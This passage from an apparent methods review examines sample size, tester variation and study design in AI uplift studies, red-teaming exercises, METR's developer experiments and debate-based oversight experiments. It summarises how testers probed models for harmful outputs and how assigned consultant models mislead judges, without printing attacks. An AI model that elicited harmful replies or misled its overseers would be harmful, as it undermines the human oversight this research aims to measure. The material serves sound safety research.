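| 12 | 72 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 180 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 384 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

At RAND's limit of 80 hours per person, the last row would take up to 30,000 hours of work.

Some of the spread came from the scenarios. The three teams in scenario 2 averaged 4.2, compared with 2.7 for those in scenario 1. Every scenario had all three conditions, so comparing teams within scenarios can remove these differences. In a sample of 12, this adds almost no precision, because each scenario's difficulty also has to be estimated. The interval would run from about −1.3 to +0.8.

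More uniform teams would increase statistical power more. Mouton and colleagues suggest recruiting more teams, standardising the skills in each team, and giving all teams the same background information at the start. If greater uniformity lowered the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.6, a study with six teams per arm could detect a gain of 1.1 points instead of 1.6, but the result would apply to a narrower range of attackers.

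### What one unusual team does to an average

RAND ran three extra teams in scenario 3, all with access to a language model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of the 15 teams. The third team was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of the 15.

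Mouton and colleagues left these teams out of the main comparison. Adding only the top-scoring team to the eight other teams that had a model would raise their average from 3.30 to 3.52 and close the gap with the control arm. Adding all three would lower the average to 3.18. A team that scores D points above the average of the other teams in an arm of n teams raises the arm's average by D/n. In an arm of four, like RAND's control arm, one team that scores two points above the others raises the average by half a point, more than twice the difference the study found.

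From these results, Mouton and colleagues infer that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a model. Walsh (2024), in a commentary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls this a valuable insight. The inference is plausible, but three teams are weak evidence for it. The researchers picked them for their unusual backgrounds, so the four-point range between them overstates how much ordinary teams differ. The top team also started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from its score would put the team behind the best of the original 12.

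No team with a similar background worked without a model, so these scores cannot show whether the models helped inexperienced or experienced people. Judging from the chat logs, the top team seems to have done well mainly because it read published research carefully.

Walsh also points out that the same difference could have been statistically significant with many more participants. In RAND's study, though, a significant difference would have been evidence that the models made plans worse. A larger study would have been useful mainly because it could have ruled out a moderate benefit.

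### A few testers produce most of the findings

Red-team participants differ in how much they do as well as in how well they do it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants to say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, compared with an average of fewer than 30 for the rest.

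Ganguli and colleagues also fitted a model with a random effect for each worker, using an automated score for how harmful the assistant's replies were, and found that some workers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less. Some workers submitted the same request repeatedly with a few words changed, which made sense because they earned a fixed sum for every five conversations.

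Controlling for the most prolific workers and for differences in effectiveness did not change the main comparisons between models. The concentration of attempts among a few workers matters more for estimates of how often people succeed. If the results of two attempts by the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, the formula for repeated tasks implies that 31,000 attempts by 50 people carry about as much information about the average success rate as one attempt each by 490 people.

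People also disagree about what counts as a success. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people with ties to regional universities in South Korea spent 45 minutes probing chatbots for stereotypes about those universities' graduates. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 counted as successes. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but with 20 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. Participants also judged for themselves how harmful the replies were, so the more sensitive ones may have been readier to call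 a reply harmful rather than better at eliciting harmful replies.

The 82 attempts were not independent. One person made eight of them, five with the same basic approach. Most participants struggled until their first success and did better afterwards, so the result of one attempt affected the next.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026) reports how far individual testers got, which is rarely recorded. More than 80 people, nominated by institutes in 14 countries, had three hours to find information hidden in seven test applications in English and seven equivalents in a regional language. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each set, but only six people, fewer than 8%, solved all 14. The organisers could count the testers who missed flaws because they had planted the flaws themselves, whereas in ordinary probing the total number of flaws is unknown.

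The success rates in the same report are shares of all attempts, so testers who made more attempts count for more. If one tester succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts and another in 2 of 2, the success rate per attempt is 16%, but the average of the two testers' own rates is 55%. Either figure can be the right one to use, depending on whether the question is about attempts or testers.

A related pattern appears among people who use AI to solve security puzzles. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 85% of contestants who reported expertise in neither AI nor such competitions completed at most one challenge. Among those who knew AI well but had little competition expertise, 91% completed several. The paper suggests that AI filled gaps in their knowledge. People who know AI well may also have stronger general technical skills, which would produce the same pattern.

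Other exercises report only totals or results by application. The first round of IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, in 2024, yielded over 1,000 successful prompts, which could have come from a hundred productive testers or from ten. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, asked testers in its pilot how many attempts they had made and how many had worked, but its example results give scores by application, not by tester.

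### The chance of missing a flaw

One confirmed success proves that a flaw exists, whoever found it, but a failure to find anything is much weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose that 2% of potential testers could find a flaw, and the organisers recruit 20 people at random. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Share of testers who can find the flaw | Chance that 20 testers miss it | Chance that 100 testers miss it | Testers needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
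|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

When testers find nothing, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of people who could find a flaw. If 14% of people could find the flaw, 20 testers would all miss it only about 5% of the time. Finding nothing with 20 testers therefore rules out, at the 95% level, only flaws that more than about 14% of such people could find. For larger groups, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of testers. A model may have millions of users, and among a million people similar to the testers, 20,000 could find a flaw that 2% can find.

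Extra attempts by the same testers may not help. Suppose 20 people make ten attempts each to find a flaw, and 2% of attempts succeed on average. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance, the group will miss the flaw less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If instead 2% of potential testers always succeed and the rest never do, the group will miss it 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), however many attempts each person makes. Real exercises fall somewhere between these extremes, and there is evidence of stable differences between testers, which move them towards the second.

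Working in teams can have a similar effect. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) describes a two-hour session in which 42 people formed four teams. If all 42 had searched independently, they would have had a 43% chance of missing a flaw that 2% of people can find. If each team had followed a single member's ideas, the session would in effect have had only four searches and a 92% chance of missing the flaw. Teams that pool their members' ideas well should come closer to 43%.

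Recruiting testers with more skill can help more than recruiting additional testers. If 20% of specialists can find a flaw, compared with 2% of the public, replacing five of 20 public testers with specialists cuts the chance that all 20 miss it from 67% to 24%. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the NIST pilot enrolled 457 people and the organisers of the next exercise drew their testers from the 30 highest scorers.

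If nine of the 457 could find a particular flaw, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 54% of the time. Thirty top scorers would probably do better if the new flaw called for the same skills. The skills may differ here, because the pilot tested meal planning, travel advice and television spoilers, while the later exercise tested office software. Selecting top scorers also makes the number of problems found a poor guide to what ordinary users would run into.

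The number of problems found therefore depends on both the model and the testers, so comparing it across exercises can mislead. Suppose two identical models share the 2% flaw, and a separate group of 20 people tests each one. There is a 44% chance that exactly one group finds the flaw, which would make the other group's model look safer.

The calculations so far assume that testers are looking in the right area. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 studies of automated methods. The instructions ranged from finding anything harmful to testing for a single named risk, and time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and that organisers should publish them with the results.

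Adding testers who follow the same instructions does little to uncover the kinds of attack a red team has missed. The 324 workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise made no attempts involving computer code, although the models' training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that recruiting more specialists, or mentioning code in the instructions, might have produced such attempts. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that appeared in none of the 38,961 attempts.

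## Experiments that test the same person with and without AI

Most of the studies described so far compared different people. In a within-subject design, each participant works both with and without AI, and researchers compare that person's two results, so stable differences in skill largely cancel out. These studies need far fewer people, but one session can change how a participant performs in the next.

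### Why pairing reduces noise

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ in both conditions, and a person's score with AI has a correlation of ρ with the same person's score without it. The variance of the difference between the two scores is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the scores of two randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of 28 points. If the correlation (ρ) between one person's scores with and without AI is 0.7, the difference between those two scores has a standard deviation of only 15.5 points.

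Averaging over N people divides the variance by N. As before, 80% power requires the true gain δ to equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

N = 2(z_α + z_β)²(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²

A within-subject study needs only one group, whose size is the number of people per arm in a parallel-group trial multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores with and without AI. For an effect of d = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.7, 19 people can give the same statistical power as 126 in a parallel-group trial. The t correction raises the 19 to 21.

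The reduction in sample size depends on ρ, the correlation between people's scores with and without AI. Detecting the same effect takes 44 people if ρ is 0.3, and 7 if it is 0.9. Even with no correlation, 63 people are enough, because each of them provides two scores.

### When AI helps some people more than others

People may also differ in how much AI helps them, as with the ten novices who answered biology questions, and pairing does not remove that difference.

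Let τ² be the variance of the true benefit between people, and suppose each person does k tasks with AI and k without. Task noise, σₑ², shrinks as k grows, but τ² does not. The variance of the estimated average benefit is

(τ² + 2σₑ²/k)/N

This never falls below τ²/N, however many tasks each person does. The table shows the effect on a study with 19 people, assuming that task noise has a variance of 120, which is what remains of a total variance of 400 when ρ is 0.7.

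| Tasks in each condition | Standard error if AI helps everyone equally | Standard error if the benefit varies (τ = 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

If the benefit varies this much, extra tasks add little precision after the first few, and researchers can improve it further only by recruiting more people. Halving the 2.3-point minimum would take 76 participants instead of 19.

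This minimum applies when researchers want to know how much AI helps people in general. If they only want to know how much it helps these 19 participants on average, they could measure that almost exactly by using enough tasks.

### Order effects and carry-over

Pairing also requires the two sessions to be comparable. People may speed up with practice or slow down as they tire. They would remember the solution if they repeated a task, so researchers need different tasks of similar difficulty.

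A counterbalanced crossover balances out the effects of practice and fatigue. A random half of the participants work with AI first, and the other half work with it second. Suppose AI adds 10 points, and practice adds 6 points to the second score. Participants who get AI second score 16 points higher with it than without it. Those who get it first score only 4 points higher with it, because practice improves their unaided score. The two differences average to 10 points, the true benefit. If everyone had worked with AI second, the researchers would have measured a benefit of 16 points.

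The same method also works when some tasks are harder than others. Some people do each task with AI and others do it without, so a hard task lowers both averages equally.

Counterbalancing fails when people learn more from working with AI than from working without it. Suppose people also learn a technique in the AI session that raises their score in the next session by 8 points. For those who had AI first, the next session is the one without AI, so their measured benefit falls from +4 to −4. The average across both groups is then 6 points instead of 10.

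The estimate is too low by half the carry-over. If people keep all of the AI's benefit after losing access, researchers will measure only half the true effect. This bias is especially misleading in a risk assessment, because the knowledge people keep is part of the uplift, yet it lowers the estimate.

Carry-over can also make AI seem more helpful than it is. People who let AI do the work in the first session may learn less than they would have learned alone, which would lower their unaided scores in the second session.

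Researchers can look for carry-over by adding up each person's two scores and comparing the totals between the half who used AI first and the half who used it second, but differences in skill do not cancel out of a total. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.7 and ten people in each half, the standard error is 3.5 points for the benefit of AI but 16.5 points for the carry-over. The check would miss a carry-over of 8 points more than nine times in ten. A longer break lets tiredness wear off, but people will still remember a useful technique the next day.

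### METR's experiment with software developers

METR has used a within-subject design to measure how AI affects programming speed. Speed matters for AI risk because companies write software to build AI. METR told its participants that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research, creating a feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones. Researchers and governments would then have less time to deal with the dangers of one generation of models before the next arrived.

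METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of such an acceleration. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

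That assessment relied on performance and staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did not assign anyone to work without AI, so it had to use judgement to separate AI's contribution from other causes. An experiment that assigns AI at random can separate them more directly.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks they already intended to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer was allowed to use AI.

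The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their misjudgment is a good reason to be cautious about surveys of how much AI speeds people up, including those METR later used in its assessment of Anthropic.

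#### Using forecasts to reduce noise

The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the model

log T = α + β × AI + γ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The error term ε covers everything else. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, which means tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI.

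The forecasts work like the baseline skill test described earlier. For tasks without AI, they correlated at 0.59 with the actual times. Once the model included them, the developer's identity explained little of the remaining variation, presumably because developers' forecasts already reflected their speed.

Even so, the published interval implies that a typical task took anywhere from about half to nearly twice the time the model predicted. The experiment needed hundreds of tasks because their completion times were so hard to predict.

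#### Why 246 tasks are not 246 people

Becker and colleagues calculated the published interval as if the tasks were independent. They argue that statistical theory does not necessarily require them to group the results by developer, because they assigned AI separately for each task and did not choose the developers at random. The interval then describes the effect on these 16 developers doing tasks of this kind.

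When the results are used to estimate the average effect for other experienced developers, the variance of the estimate can't fall below τ²/N, and N is at most 16. The developers did between 2 and 28 tasks each, and the five most active did 112 of the 246, so the sample is about as informative about that average as 14 developers who did equal numbers of tasks.

Suppose the true effect of AI varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, or roughly 20% in either direction. The 95% interval would then run from about 1% faster to 44% slower, so the slowdown would no longer be statistically significant.

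Becker and colleagues also calculated intervals that account for grouping by developer. Most were similar to the published one, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The effect may therefore not have varied much between developers, but 16 people are too few to measure that variation well.

AI appeared to slow down 12 of the 16 developers. It may have slowed the other four too, because a typical developer did only about 15 tasks, and the standard error for one person's effect was around 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. If AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, chance alone would have made about five of the 16 seem faster with it.

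Results for small subgroups are even less stable. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that people might need long practice to benefit. After publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the study. AI had seemed to slow that developer down, and when both were included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell to roughly zero.

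#### Possible biases in the comparison

Randomising each task protects against many order effects, but the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks that didn't allow AI when they had the most energy, AI would look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

Carry-over was probably a smaller problem. The developers already knew their projects well, and learning how to fix one bug often helps little with another. Dropping each developer's first AI-allowed tasks, up to eight of them, made little difference to the result, so early inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown.

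Developers also did not always follow the assignments. In a sample of screen recordings, they used no AI in 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and used AI in 3 of the 54 tasks that prohibited it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which may differ slightly from the effect of using it. Some tasks were never finished, but the slowdown was still 21% among developers who completed all of theirs.

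### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers increasingly refused to work without AI, a problem that more data could not solve.

| Study and developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
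|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates favour AI, but METR (2026) considers them unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

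Researchers can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks from the study. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 17% of the total time. If developers withhold every task that AI speeds up, researchers will find no benefit. A bigger study would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

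Some evidence suggests that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. In the first experiment, AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the second experiment and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers withheld were therefore probably ones where AI would have saved more time than average.

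Randomisation did not fully prevent problems with the tasks that developers submitted, either. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long any single task took.

METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks. But people might refuse to join a study that could deny them AI for all their tasks. The design also has less statistical power because it compares different people.

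Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

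Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse, and they could not choose tasks that favoured AI. But the pilot measured the difference between two models rather than the uplift from having one. Different people used the two models, so differences in skill add noise again.

### Meta's study of hacking, with AI always second

An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong when everyone works in the same order. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model helped people break into practice computers. The 62 participants were Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each person spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with the search engine and the model.

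Each challenge had four phases, ending with full control of the practice computer. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a 22% increase (P = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (P = 0.75). No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

Wan and colleagues randomised which challenge came first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should not have biased the comparison. But every participant used the model second, so the seven extra phases could have come from the model, from an hour of practice, or from chance.

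Practice in the first hour would have made the model look better in the second. Participants could reuse techniques and were still warmed up after a break of only five to ten minutes. The model could also have looked worse because some sessions ran late and may have cut into people's next meetings, and because one participant waited for it to finish its answers so that the observers would have the full text. The study cannot separate these effects, and their sizes are unknown.

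It could also have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose the number of phases each novice completed had a standard deviation of 0.9, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two hours. With 31 novices, the model would have had to add about 0.45 phases per person, or 14 in total, for a paired comparison to have 80% power. Wan and colleagues observed half that increase.

Their analysis may have reduced power further. They used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups finish. The standard version assumes the two sets of results come from different people, so it loses the main advantage of testing each person twice.

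Reversing the order for half of the participants would have balanced practice and fatigue, but it might have introduced carry-over. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they learned faster or more efficiently with the model. If they did, those who used it first would have taken some of that knowledge into the hour without it. People also seemed to learn from AI in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), where those who worked with a language model on defensive tasks became significantly better at detecting intrusions in network data and reported learning a great deal.

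A better design would have given everyone an hour with only the search engine, then randomly chosen half of them to use the model in the second hour while the others continued without it. Both groups would have had the same practice beforehand, and nobody would have lost access to the model after learning from it. The first hour would also have measured baseline skill. If scores in the two hours had a correlation of 0.7, this design would need about 64 people in total to detect an effect of d = 0.5, which is almost exactly the number Meta had. An ideal paired study would need 19, and a trial without a baseline test would need 126.

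The Llama 3 405B results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable. The study of cybersecurity competitions discussed earlier is more recent, but it compared contestants with different expertise, so it does not show how much AI improved each contestant's performance.

### Choosing between the designs

The best design depends on how much learning carries over from one session to the next and how many people are available. In the earlier crossover example, a carry-over of 8 points biases the result by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.7. The table shows the typical error from bias and noise together.

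| Total participants | Crossover | Parallel-group trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 85 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

With 20 people, the crossover's estimate is usually closer to the truth, even though carry-over biases it, because the parallel-group trial's estimate is so noisy. With 200 people, the parallel-group trial is more accurate, so carry-over is a bigger problem in a large crossover than in a small one.

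Within-subject designs work best for short, separate tasks, where doing one teaches people little about the others. A developer can fix one bug with AI and an unrelated one without it, and a judge in an oversight experiment can assess many answers in several conditions. Researchers should randomise the condition for each task, or at least balance the order, and consider the number of people as well as the number of tasks when they plan the study. They also need participants who are willing to work without AI, and METR found it increasingly hard to get them.

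Parallel groups are better when participants spend weeks learning the skill that the study measures. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, someone who had learned to grow cells with a model's help could not then have been tested as a novice without the model. A baseline skill test can recover some of the precision lost by not testing each person in both conditions, as long as the test does not teach the skill.

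## Experiments on human oversight of AI

Oversight experiments often collect dozens of judgements from each person, but several well-known ones have had fewer than 25 judges. The large number of judgements can make a result look more precise than it is.

The experiments concern scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers pick questions that they know the answers to but the judges cannot answer alone, then give the judges one of three kinds of help. In assisted judgement, the judge talks to a model that tries to help but is sometimes wrong. In debate, two models (or two people in their place) argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time and the judge does not know when.

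Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison, because the adviser tries to mislead the judge in half of the sessions and has no opponent to object.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked 194 online workers questions about stories of around 5,000 words, allowing 90 seconds with each story. Workers had either the story alone, the story with quotations picked out by professional writers, or the story with those quotations and a written argument for each of two answers. On about half of the questions, the quotations raised accuracy from 68% with the story alone to 73%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (72%).

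Low power does not explain this result. Three workers judged each of the published dataset's 1,472 questions in each condition, for a total of about 13,000 judgements, or nearly 70 per worker. The 95% interval for the effect of the arguments extends only about 3 points on either side of the estimate, so a gain of more than 2 points is unlikely.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals and allowed five minutes per judgement. It used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. After the rebuttals, judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and 75% without them. When the researchers paid them to abstain unless they were fairly sure, the figures were 65% and 67%. The analysis compared each judge's accuracy with and without arguments, which allows for differences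 in skill, and found no effect. This null result is much weaker evidence than the earlier one because the published test statistics imply that only 13 judges contributed to the comparison. If the benefit of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a study with 13 judges could reliably detect only an average gain of about 7 points or more.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), five people answered exam questions and five others answered reading questions under a time limit. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a model, then 100 different ones without it. Among the four people analysed in each group, accuracy was 57% without the model and 75% with it on the exam questions, and 49% without it and 77% with it on the reading questions.

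Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth person in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because the experiment needed judges who knew less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice when assistance doesn't help. If the two excluded people had gained nothing from the model, the average gains would have been 15 and 23 points instead of 18 and 28. The model would still have helped, but four people are too few to estimate precisely how much it would help others. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain on the exam questions would run from about 5 to 31 points.

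*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result for debate. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges could not read the story and saw only the passages that debaters quoted. Across 413 sessions, about 22 per person, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (P = 0.04).

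That P value assumes the sessions were independent. It corresponds to 130 correct judgements in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, and the interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. One more correct consultancy judgement would have raised the P value to about 0.07. Michael and colleagues also fitted a model with a random effect for each judge, which gave P = 0.049. According to that model, an average judge would judge 86% of human debates correctly, compared with 90% for a judge one standard deviation better and 79% for a judge one standard deviation worse. The model has no random effect for the question or the debaters, though these also varied.

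In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and used the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the other judges and explained their decisions well. These 21 gave 953 judgements on 47 questions, an average of about 45 per judge. Accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help, although the last figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

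Each judge in that experiment used every method, and the researchers varied which questions went with which method from judge to judge. Differences in judge skill therefore largely cancel out of the comparison, even though the analysis apparently did not include a random effect.

### Sampling questions as well as people

An oversight experiment samples both judges and questions, and researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for new judges and new questions. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, explain that conventional power calculations fail here because they ignore random variation among the questions.

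Suppose p judges each answer q questions, half by debate and half by consultancy, and the researchers balance the design so that each question appears under both methods. Stable skill and the general difficulty of questions then cancel, as in other within-subject comparisons. The variance of the estimated difference between the methods behaves like

V_people/p + V_questions/q + V_rest/(pq)

V_people is the variance between judges in how much better they do with debate. V_questions is the variance between questions in how much debate helps. V_rest covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or an unlucky choice of quotation. Adding questions shrinks the V_questions and V_rest terms but does not reduce V_people/p, and adding judges does not reduce V_questions/q.

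#### Ten judges and 200 questions

In a hypothetical study, 10 judges each answer 200 questions, giving 1,000 judgements with debate and 1,000 with consultancy. Accuracy is near 80% with both methods but 5 percentage points higher with debate.

Suppose a researcher treats all 2,000 judgements as independent and scores each right answer as 100 and each wrong one as 0. At 80% accuracy, one answer has a variance of 80 × 20 = 1,600. Each method's average over 1,000 judgements has a variance of 1.6, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 3.2, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, so debate appears to help.

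Now suppose the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 8 points between judges and 20 points between questions. V_people is 64 and V_questions is 400. The independent calculation corresponds to a V_rest of 6,400, since 6,400/2,000 = 3.2. The full variance is

64/10 + 400/200 + 6,400/2,000 = 6.4 + 2.0 + 3.2 = 11.6

The standard error is 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to 12. It is twice as wide as before and includes zero. More than half of the variance comes from having only ten judges.

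If debate had no average benefit, the researcher who assumed independence would find a significant difference in about 30% of such experiments, instead of 5%. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that an analysis that includes only one of the two samples can be seriously biased in this way.

The table shows the standard error for other numbers of judges and questions, under the same assumptions.

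| Judges | Questions answered by each | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.6 |

Doubling the number of judges increases precision as much as multiplying the number of questions by ten. The design in the last row is limited by too few questions rather than too few judges, because 200 judges who all answer the same ten questions provide little evidence about other questions.

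Each judge can answer a subset of the questions. If 100 judges each answer 20 questions from a pool of 200, the last term becomes V_rest divided by the 2,000 judgements made, and the standard error falls to 2.4 points. This takes no more judgements than the original design, but researchers must recruit and train ten times as many people.

The same assumptions give a rough check on Khan and colleagues' result, a 10-point advantage for debate over consultancy. If their 953 judgements were independent, the interval for that advantage would be about 5 to 15 points. Allowing for variation among the 21 judges and 47 questions widens it to about 2 to 18 points. Debate still comes out ahead, and the small number of questions adds more uncertainty here than the small number of judges.

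### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have generally recruited more judges and asked less of each one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. The researchers kept 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debate tasks and 6.6 consultancy tasks, which implies about 51 people in debate and 68 in consultancy. Both belief groups judged claims more accurately after debate, though the mainstream group benefited more.

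An analysis of these sessions has to group them by judge. If any two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 448 debates would provide about as much information on average accuracy as 250 independent debates, and the 448 consultancies about as much as 290 independent consultancies.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether legal cases met a list of requirements for a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when the defendant does not respond. One group worked with an AI assistant and another without it. Each person reviewed 12 cases, and each group gave 204 evaluations, so there were 17 people per group. Because the groups were made up of different people, differences in reviewers' skill do not cancel out when the groups are compared. If reviewers were right about 80% of the time and their skill had a standard deviation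 of 8 percentage points, an experiment of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points, whereas a calculation that ignored differences in skill would give 11.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) avoids repeated judgements almost entirely. Each of 400 online participants did a practice round and then judged which side in one main debate had accused the real culprit in a story. The researchers analysed 369 of them, after excluding those who read too fast or failed a check on the story. Because each person gave only one main judgement, the analysis needs no random effect for judges. But the story check came after the verdict, so excluding people who failed it could have made the conditions less comparable, as in a per-protocol analysis.

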